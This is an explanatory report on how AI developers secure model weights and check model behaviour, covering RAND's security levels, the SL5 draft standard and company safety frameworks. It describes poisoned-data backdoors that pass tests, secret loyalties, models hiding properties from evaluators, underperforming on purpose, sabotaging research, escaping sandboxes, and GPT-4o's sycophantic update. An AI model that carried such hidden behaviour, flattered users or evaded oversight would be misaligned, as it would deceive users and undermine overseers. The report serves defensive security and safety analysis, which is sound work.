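# Where model weight security ends and behavioural alignment assurance begins inside AI developers

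## Two questions about one model: is it unaltered, and does it behave?

AI developers apply both model weight security and behavioural assurance to the same trained model. Weight security consists of the controls that stop people from stealing, copying, altering or replacing the model's weights without permission. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with its architecture (the fixed layout of its calculations) they determine what it does. Behavioural assurance is evidence and argument that the model acts as its developer intends, including in situations that nobody tested. Security staff usually handle the weights, while safety or alignment researchers handle the behaviour. Each group depends on the other's work, because a good test result means little if someone has since replaced the model, and weight security does not make a model safe if it was harmful from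 the start.

### One model, from data to users

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, divides development into six stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a product, releasing it, and monitoring it afterwards. It notes that outsiders know little about how companies carry out these stages for their most advanced models. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Its makers released the data, the code and the intermediate versions, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built the models.

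For the larger version, which has 32 billion weights, the team started with about 9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of cleaned text and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion from it. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Pre-training took a little over six weeks, most of it on 1,024 specialised chips. The team then did two short runs on selected maths, code and question-answering text, merged the results, tested them and decided which versions to keep. During training, the software saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment.

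A model fresh from pre-training can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning, which is further training to change a trained model's behaviour, took about nine more days. The team trained on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good responses. Throughout the process, the team used evaluation, meaning set tasks with scored results, to choose data and checkpoints, and finally to compare the finished model with its rivals. The work took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, and would have cost about $2.75 million at a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour. State-of-the-art commercial models are much bigger, and their pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

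In the last stage, serving, computers load the finished weights and answer users' requests. Users of a commercial product rarely use the model on its own. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is the system around it, with a chat window, content processing and web access. Such a system usually includes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of each user's message. In a post on protecting models from tampering, Google (2025) points out that different teams, and sometimes different companies, usually handle the original training, the fine-tuning and building the application. Each hand-over gives an intruder or a malicious employee another chance to interfere.

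### What each control establishes

The three classic aims of information security are confidentiality, integrity and availability. The *information security* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines them in the wording of American law. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", and a thief who copies a model's weights breaches it. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". An attacker breaches it by planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Availability means timely and reliable access. Flooding a data centre with traffic until the service stops is an attack on availability.

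These examples come from *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. Their definition covers the weights, the training data, and the machines that train and serve the model. They think the market already pushes companies to keep services running, and that confidentiality has had growing attention since RAND, a US research organisation, set out what it would take to protect weights from theft, but they found no comparable framework for integrity.

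The basic tool for checking integrity is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If a single weight changes, the fingerprint changes. A developer can record the hash of an approved checkpoint, sign it with a digital key and have every server compare fingerprints before it loads the model. Google, with the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, released the first stable version of a signing tool for this purpose in April 2025. Google says the tool lets users verify that the model in an application is exactly the one its developers created. It also says this guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If an intruder has already influenced the training, the developer will unknowingly sign the compromised checkpoint, and the signature will be valid. Banerjee and Aarne point out that there is also no fixed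 fingerprint to compare during training, because the weights keep changing.

Behavioural assurance rests mainly on evaluations and on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke the model into misbehaving. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the steps the company then took before updating ChatGPT: automated test sets, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations that could block a launch, and a trial on a small number of users. Such tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability or fault than at showing that it lacks one. Seth and Sankarapu point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that a model that hides a property during evaluation produces the same behavioural record as a model that never had it. They want examiners to look at the model's internal computations as well,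 but concede that the methods are not yet mature enough to solve this problem.

Integrity checks test whether a model is what its authorised makers produced, while behavioural assurance tests whether what they produced acts as intended. A model that passes one kind of test may still fail the other.

The division of labour roughly follows the same line. Security engineers typically manage access controls, signing keys, logs and checkpoint storage. Safety and alignment researchers design evaluations and red-team exercises, sometimes with outside testers. At OpenAI, experienced model designers handled the hands-on sessions. The people who build the model tend to own the training data and code, so the source of its behaviour may fall outside both teams' responsibilities. Companies differ, and their public accounts of who does what are incomplete.

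### One change, four outcomes

Suppose a developer serves a coding assistant from a checkpoint that passed its evaluations, and the security team has that checkpoint's hash. The servers then start loading a different checkpoint, made by fine-tuning the old one for a few more hours. Someone may or may not have approved the change. The assistant may still write sound code, or it may now introduce security holes.

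| The change | Integrity control | Behavioural assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised, behaviour acceptable | Passes it correctly | Passes it correctly |
| Authorised, behaviour harmful | Misses it: the hash matches the approved checkpoint | Should notice it |
| Unauthorised, behaviour acceptable | Should notice it: the hash does not match | Misses it: the code is fine |
| Unauthorised, behaviour harmful | Should notice it, unless the tampering came before the signature | Should notice it, unless the harm waits for a cue |

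Even a harmless, approved update requires the security team to register a new hash and the evaluators to rerun their tests, since the old results are for a file no longer in use.

Hashes and signatures cannot detect that an approved change has made a model behave badly. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Nobody had tampered with the model, so an integrity check on the served weights would have passed throughout. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Behavioural assurance should have caught the problem, but the automated evaluations generally looked good, and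 so did the user trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It began a full rollback three days after completing the release.

The reverse case is an engineer who fine-tunes the assistant to fix an annoying habit, skips the approval and does no damage. Behavioural tests would find nothing wrong, but the mismatched hash still matters, because the developer's safety evidence concerns a different checkpoint and because the next person to use the same route may have worse motives. In February 2025, an xAI employee changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok so that it would ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to a co-founder quoted in Fortune (2025), the employee thought the change would help and didn't ask anyone to confirm it. Users noticed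 because xAI makes Grok's system prompt public and it is in plain English, whereas they could not have spotted a change to the model's weights by reading them.

Either control might detect a change that is both unauthorised and harmful. Three months later, Grok began bringing up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that had circumvented its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The behaviour was obvious. But integrity checks cover only the files that someone has thought to include, and this modification too was to the system prompt, so a hash of the weights alone would have matched.

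A stealthier attacker could defeat both controls on the coding assistant. If the attacker adds malicious material to the fine-tuning data before anyone computes a hash, the developer signs the tampered checkpoint as its own. If the planted behaviour appears only in response to a rare cue, the model also passes the tests. To everyone inside the company, the result looks like the approved, well-behaved update in the first row of the table.

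### Why software integrity transfers only partly

Ordinary software has a milder form of the problem. The documentation for PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, warns that a signed attestation shows users where a package came from, "but not whether you should trust it". But a programmer who doubts a package can read its code. Other programmers wrote its rules line by line, and reviewers can compare those rules with what the program is supposed to do. If the build is reproducible, anyone can also compile the published source and confirm that it produces exactly the program they are running.

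In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this applies to language models. Little of it does, even in the most favourable case, where a model's weights, data and training code are all public. Reading the weights does not show how the model will behave. The training data shapes behaviour, but there is too much of it to inspect in depth, by hand or with automated tools, and a few poisoned documents are often enough to plant a backdoor. Retraining cannot replace a reproducible build either, because two runs of a current frontier pipeline on the same data give different weights, and very few organisations could afford the second run. The comparison concerns an outside user deciding whether to trust a developer. A developer's own staff are better placed, since they have the logs and can question colleagues, but they also face the volume of data and the randomness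 of training.

Poisoned data changes the weights, since training on different text produces different numbers. But investigators have nothing to compare those weights with, because nobody made the checkpoint that untampered data would have produced. Direct interference with finished weights is easier to catch. Setting weights to zero leaves conspicuous zeros, adding random noise raises the model's error sharply above the level logged for earlier checkpoints, and replacing the whole set of weights causes a hash mismatch. Banerjee adds in a blog post on the same subject that developers may be moving so fast that they skip the check even though they have the evidence.

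Better records would help, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the links between cryptography and AI, notes that even exact knowledge of the training data does not determine how a model will behave, because the training procedure and computing environment also affect it. Inspecting the weights has limits too. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that, for a restricted class of neural networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor and leave the model statistically close to an honestly trained one, even for an examiner who sees every weight. These networks begin with a fixed layer of random numbers, and the proof does not extend to the large language models that companies serve. In those models, according to Banerjee and Aarne, examining the internals can often reveal backdoors that behavioural tests miss.

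### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by what the attacker wants from the model. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion plants behaviour in the model so that it advances the attacker's interests. For example, a sabotaged coding assistant writes worse code, while a subverted one might write excellent code with one weakness that the attacker knows how to use.

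Ordinary performance benchmarks should reveal most sabotage. Banerjee allows for exceptions, since an attack could hurt real work without lowering the scores, and a drop in the scores does not identify its cause. Subversion is harder to detect, and it varies in sophistication. A systematic political slant is the easiest kind to find, because it shows up whenever evaluators ask enough questions on sensitive topics, while a backdoor can stay inactive through every test. The IAPS report treats secret loyalties as the most severe long-term threat. A secret loyalty is a model's undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would pursue those interests in any situation, without needing a trigger. Poisoned data could produce either this or a simple backdoor, and the difference lies mostly in how capable the model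 is.

It is less clear how much simple backdoors matter, and Banerjee is openly unsure. A backdoor that responds to a common cue, such as any American codebase, could do enormous damage, but developers would probably find it in testing before release. One that responds to an obscure string is easier to hide but activates only in the few places where that string occurs.

Secret loyalties also show a problem with defining integrity by authorisation alone. A chief executive with the power to override security controls could order staff to train such a loyalty into a model, and every signature on the resulting checkpoint would be valid. If integrity means only that authorised people produced the model, this model would still qualify. The IAPS definition counts this as a breach because it covers secret modifications as well as unauthorised ones. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives for particular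 scrutiny because they can pass off unusual access as a business need and may have influence over the reviews that would expose them.

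## How weight security works, and what it leaves out

Most public discussion of weight security builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sets out what it would take to stop attackers of different strengths from stealing a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the best of its time. Later work has borrowed its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which grade protection against theft. Only some of the measures used to reach these levels also make a model harder to tamper with.

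### What RAND set out to protect

RAND's study focuses "exclusively on the risk from theft, copying, or mimicry of the weights" of frontier models. Mimicry means reproducing a model's abilities without taking the file, for example by training a new model on many of the old one's answers. RAND calls the model's integrity and availability important but leaves them out, along with misuse of the model through ordinary public access and plans for limiting harm after a theft. Its list of attacks also omits data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to make a model misbehave, because an attacker is unlikely to need it to steal weights.

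RAND concentrated on weights partly because a thief gains so much from them. The weights are the product of training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing a model from scratch takes computing power, data and know-how, but a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model. Running it costs an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer cannot monitor or restrict what the thief does with it.

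The other reason is that weights are easier to defend than the alternatives. A frontier model takes up terabytes of storage, so copying it takes time and produces network traffic that a defender can notice. Most employees need to use the model but don't need to read the file. By contrast, an engineer can memorise an architecture and leave with it, and much training data comes from public sources that the developer never controlled.

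Neither reason applies well to integrity. A multi-terabyte file is harder to steal, but someone who wants to change the model's behaviour doesn't need to move it. They can tamper with the training data instead, which RAND set aside partly because developers have so little control over it.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security), six government specialists in national security, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, RAND listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories, ranging from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery, hidden devices and military takeover. RAND included an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out, if most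 of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. Some of the attacks are cheap; for example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined a security level for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper limit of the operation |
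|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but existing access |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources |
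| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

For each attack and each class of attacker, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. Bribing an employee scored 1 for amateurs and opportunists, 4 for crime syndicates and standard state operations, and 5 for top-priority state operations. Getting a spy hired scored 1 for everyone except states. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible only for states, so a company that worries only about criminals could overlook them.

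These scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers but much less about states. RAND warns that its estimates may be too low, because the best operations stay hidden for years and many never become public.

### What the levels require

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL1, the developer encrypts the weights as best it can, keeps them mainly in the guarded data centres of ordinary cloud companies, limits access to the groups of employees who need it, and logs which account opened the weights and when. Staff log in with a password and a second factor, and the IT team installs most software updates within two weeks. RAND considers SL1 unreliable against all but the most trivial attackers. At SL2, the developer also moves the weights off laptops and onto servers, strengthens the encryption and brings in outside testers.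 SL2 is still designed on the assumption that no employee is hostile, although RAND regards insiders as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

SL3 should stop insiders and organised criminals, and its measures are designed for an attacker who already has some unexpected access. Employees can no longer copy the weights for themselves. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limits on what comes out, at most 50 work on them directly in an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve every full copy, and at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. The company also checks the background of every employee, screens those with access to the weights every six months and sweeps its premises for unauthorised devices about once a month. It hires an elite outside team to attack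 its systems and gives that team real employee credentials so that it can act as an insider. The company must also have two independent layers of defence, each able to hold if the other fails completely.

The experts disagreed sharply about limiting how many people can access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

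At SL4, hardware enforces some of the restrictions that software enforces at SL3. The number of independent security layers rises to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND states the aim of SL5 more cautiously than those of the other levels, saying that someone could "plausibly" claim such a system would thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. At SL5, training and much research would take place on a network with no outside connection, and no more than 50 gigabytes of data could leave it each month. To serve users, the company would keep the weights in sealed devices that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Armed guards would protect the site, nobody would work on the system alone, and the company would use only software that it wrote itself or got from exceptionally trusted suppliers.

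SL5 also trades some availability for secrecy. If staff lose an encryption key, the data it protects cannot be recovered. They are also not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a service that users depend on.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed widely about what the top levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

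### What the main measures do for integrity

RAND chose these measures to prevent theft. How much each one also protects the integrity of the weights depends largely on whether it controls write access as well as read access.

Keeping few copies of the weights makes them easier to protect, because each copy is another target. An attacker can steal the weights from one forgotten copy on a poorly protected server, even if every other copy is secure. Storing the weights in a few central places also helps protect their integrity, because the security team has fewer files to check and can identify the approved version. The drawback is that if someone alters the central copy before anyone checks it, every server that loads from it receives the altered model.

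At SL3, even authorised users reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. For ordinary use, the software can accept text and return text. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests an interface that lets trusted researchers send training signals to the model without seeing the weights. This protects secrecy well, but fine-tuning changes the weights by design, so a researcher who can't steal the model could still train it to behave differently. Multi-party authorisation helps here, but RAND applies it to copying the weights and changing sensitive code, not to the content of each training run.

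RAND also describes a looser arrangement, in which researchers can run any code they like on the weights but can take out only a small amount of data, for example one gigabyte a month for each of at most 50 researchers. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model, but 50 working together would need only 20 months. Because a copy with less precise numbers can work nearly as well, RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, which would cut the 20 months to two. RAND also suggests a ceiling for this arrangement of one per cent of the weights per year. Fifty full quotas would far exceed that, so a developer with a model of this size would need smaller quotas.

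**Encryption.** Encrypted weights are useless to a thief who lacks the key. But anyone with the key can decrypt the weights, change them and encrypt them again, and the change can't be reliably detected without a hash or signature as well. In a separate list of security controls, RAND recommends verifying weights with hashes, checksums and digital signatures, and includes model poisoning among the threats these checks address. The 2024 benchmarks include a similar check only for software. At SL3, the developer keeps a locked reference copy of the programs that protect the weights and frequently compares the programs in use against it. As described, this check would detect changes to the access-control software but not to the model. RAND did not focus on integrity in general, but notes that developers could extend the method to it.

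A chip normally has to work on decrypted weights, which leaves them exposed in the computer's memory. Confidential computing decrypts and uses the weights inside a protected area of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. RAND recommends that the key never leave that area, and that the area run only signed code that auditors have examined and that returns nothing except the model's answers. Its experts overwhelmingly favoured the technique, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. It also protects integrity better than the other measures, since an intruder cannot simply swap in different code. However, the hardware will still run a tampered checkpoint unless someone has also specified which checkpoint it may load.

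**Limits on outgoing bandwidth.** At SL4 and above, hardware restricts how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored, for example to five per cent of their size per year. This works even against an undetected thief. Some of RAND's experts thought it extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and a serious obstacle to normal work. It does not protect the model's integrity, because altering a model requires sending data in, and the limit applies only to data going out.

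### The SL5 draft standard

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that draws on security staff from AI developers, government and data-centre companies, widened the aim. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), seeks to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. Besides the weights, it covers research software, a model's outputs, which a rival could use to imitate the model, and its inputs, which an attacker could use to plant a backdoor. Its main use case is a developer that is close to automating AI research and uses its most valuable model mostly inside the company.

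The design by Thiergart and colleagues centres on the weight enclave, an isolated zone within a network that already has no outside connection. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals all happen inside the enclave. Only tested, signed code may run there, and staff may not write and run code interactively, which makes some safety research harder. Operations on the weights need two authorised people, at least one of them with the highest level of vetting. A physical cap limits outgoing data, and anything larger must leave on encrypted disks. They concede that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The cap is also effective only if the model is much larger than the output the company needs from it.

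The signed-code rule and the two-person rule control who can change a model more tightly than RAND's benchmarks do. But a change can have a valid signature and two approvals and still be a bad change.

The draft also requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it. People must review at least a sample of what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues treat poisoned training data as a form of malicious code. They acknowledge that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so the standard depends in part on research that has not yet succeeded.

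Misaligned models are a bigger gap. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat, but this draft has no measures specific to it. They think defences against states already cover much of the problem and expect later versions to address it more directly. Their argument is persuasive for theft, because a cap on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or the model is sending it. It is less persuasive for sabotage, because in the draft's main use case the model designs and runs research experiments as part of its ordinary work, in confined environments outside the enclaves. A model that quietly skewed those experiments would be using permissions the company had given it.

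The draft is meant to give developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Current hardware falls short of SL5. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, protecting memory and checking code depend on the host computer's processor. Vendors of commercial confidential computing also do not claim that it resists physical attack.

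### Protecting the know-how as well

In July 2026, RAND extended its framework from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Someone who steals such an insight could save years of work without taking any weights.

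They list 44 ways to obtain insights, again in nine categories, and define five insight security levels that match the same five classes of attacker. These levels add to the weight security levels. A company first needs suitable protection for its weights, partly because the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, and then takes further steps to protect its insights. It can aim for different levels for each, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its insights.

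Insights are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. A few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to pass one on. A bandwidth cap that would delay the transfer of a terabyte for years doesn't stop someone from sharing an insight in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore centre their approach on compartmentalisation, so that each employee knows only what their work requires and few people know the whole. At the upper levels, this can mean isolated buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

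The 2026 framework broadens what developers should keep secret, but its aim, like that of the framework it extends, is still to stop valuable things from getting out.

### What is known about developers' actual security

A security level can describe what a company aims for or what it has shown it can withstand, and the two are easy to confuse. Much of the public evidence from 2026 about actual security relates to OpenAI and comes from a criminal case, former employees and the company's own statements.

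On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that someone had hidden it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October. He was charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's announcement. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that officials said the device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology.

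In October, prosecutors asked a judge to keep Alfozan in custody until trial and also alleged that he had Saudi backing (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing*). They say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). These allegations have not been tested at trial. By 25 November he was free on bond, and his lawyer looked forward to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

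If the allegations are true, this was an insider collecting insights of the kind that RAND's second study covers. The charge concerns recorded speech, so it provides little evidence of how well OpenAI protects its weights. The case is mixed evidence about the company's security in general. Staff found the device within days, sooner than the monthly sweeps that RAND proposes for SL3 would have guaranteed. But prosecutors also say that cameras had recorded Alfozan on several earlier dates near the room, which he was not authorised to enter.

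Former employees describe a longer-standing problem. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Staff took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. Its size and complexity may once have discouraged intruders, but AI agents can now search it. According to a court filing, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

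OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told reporters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. It also said its recent actions show its security programme working. One person told AsiaOne that in August an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve security infrastructure. The critics are mostly anonymous and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring people, so neither account establishes OpenAI's security level. The complaints are mainly about code and research documents. A company could be careless with those and still guard its weights well, though someone who reads the code that handles the weights may learn how to reach them.

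Helping to write a security standard doesn't prove that a company meets it either. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for contributing to the draft SL5 standard, but neither company has thereby been shown to meet it. RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so companies can't earn a RAND certificate. The SL5 draft would let a company's own security chief or site security manager accredit its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

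Results from attempted break-ins would be better evidence than a stated target. RAND's benchmarks include several such tests. At SL4, for example, the developer places software next to the weights that continually tries to copy itself to an address on the internet. A separate team starts inside the secure environment and looks for ways to get information out. Both tests measure whether the model can leak. To test integrity, the team would have to alter a checkpoint, or swap in one it had fine-tuned, and see whether anyone noticed.

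## How company frameworks and laws divide the duties

A developer has to meet one of RAND's security levels only if it has promised to, usually in its safety framework, a document that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. METR, a non-profit evaluator, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and treats weight security and deployment safeguards as separate components. It describes weight security as measures to prevent unauthorised actors from accessing the weights. This covers many attempts at tampering, since an intruder needs access to alter a model, but not harmful changes by staff who are allowed to work on it.

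### What triggers each duty at three companies

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. Three of these cover misuse, in which a model gives serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with cyberattacks, or with large-scale manipulation. For all three, the company recommends "Security Level 2+", meaning RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could, at about the same cost, do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities.

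Google DeepMind defines security mitigations as protection against exfiltration (copying the weights out) and unauthorised modification. Its stated reason is that either could allow someone to remove the safeguards trained into the model.

Checks for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, have a separate, lower trigger. They begin when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. From then on, the company periodically assesses the risk, including from sensitive internal uses such as automating AI research. Before an external release or a high-risk internal use, "the appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify, must find the remaining risk acceptable.

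OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A "High" rating in any of the three requires security controls of a matching standard. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because a model that can get past sandboxes (closed environments for running code) or monitoring could leave OpenAI unable to track its other risks. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls, though OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for any model rated High.

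OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

OpenAI's newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), explains how the company meets its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer one commits the company to protecting weights and training data from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise" and to maintaining their confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its examples of safeguards include encryption, approval by several people, staff screening and restricted network access for running models. They do not include checking that the weights are unaltered, although OpenAI says the list is not exhaustive.

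Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own, because a developer that paused to meet them might lose ground to less careful rivals.

The policy has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For the weapons thresholds, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, its existing safeguards against misuse and theft. For automated research, it plans to log all critical development activity in one place. AI would search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders (people and AI systems), and training processes or data that conflict with the constitution, Anthropic's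 public statement of how its models should act. Anthropic also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically.

Unauthorised modification appears only among the recommendations to the industry. One very broad recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use its models, modified or not, to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to restrict everyone up to the chief executive.

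At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's risk reports and the decisions that follow from them. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' models being risky too, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must also approve.

Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's published history that in May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. Before then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from automated research came mainly from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company. The explanation covers only theft by human insiders, although an employee who could steal a model might also be able to alter it.

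The table covers five risks. "Explicit" means that the text names the risk, and "implied" means that a broader duty would reasonably include it.

| Risk | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Explicit: section 2.1.1 | Explicit: governance framework, section 3 | Explicit: section 1 |
| Weight alteration | Explicit: section 2.1.1 | Implied: governance framework, section 3, "integrity" | Explicit, but only as an industry recommendation: section 1 |
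| Training-data tampering | Explicit, but only as an optional measure: section 2.1.1 | Implied: governance framework, section 3, protection of training data | Implied: section 1, search for data that conflicts with the constitution |
| Evaluation tampering | Implied: section 3.2.1, models that evade oversight | Implied: Preparedness Framework, section 2.3, models that underperform on purpose | Explicit, but only as an industry recommendation: section 1, evidence that AI may have manipulated |
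| Misaligned behaviour | Explicit: sections 3.1.2 and 3.2.1 | Explicit: Preparedness Framework, section 2.2; governance framework, section 2.4 | Explicit: sections 1 and 3.3 |

All three companies' frameworks cover theft and misaligned behaviour, but they are weaker on tampering. This weakness is made worse because most of the events that prompt a new assessment depend on capability. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment for a later version of a model only if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further measures for a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

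A backdoor need not make a model more capable, so an update containing one might not trigger any of these assessments. Other checks could still find it. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, Google DeepMind periodically reassesses models that have reached its misalignment trigger, and OpenAI may run lighter tests on an updated model. But these schedules don't guarantee a check between the tampering and the release.

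### How practice has moved ahead of the frameworks

Some of the companies' more recent documents connect security and behaviour more closely. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes weight security in its argument about misalignment, as one of the interventions that can block a misaligned model, alongside sandboxes and reviews of code changes. It also argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. That claim depends on the company's security as well as its alignment research, because it concerns what people might do to the model.

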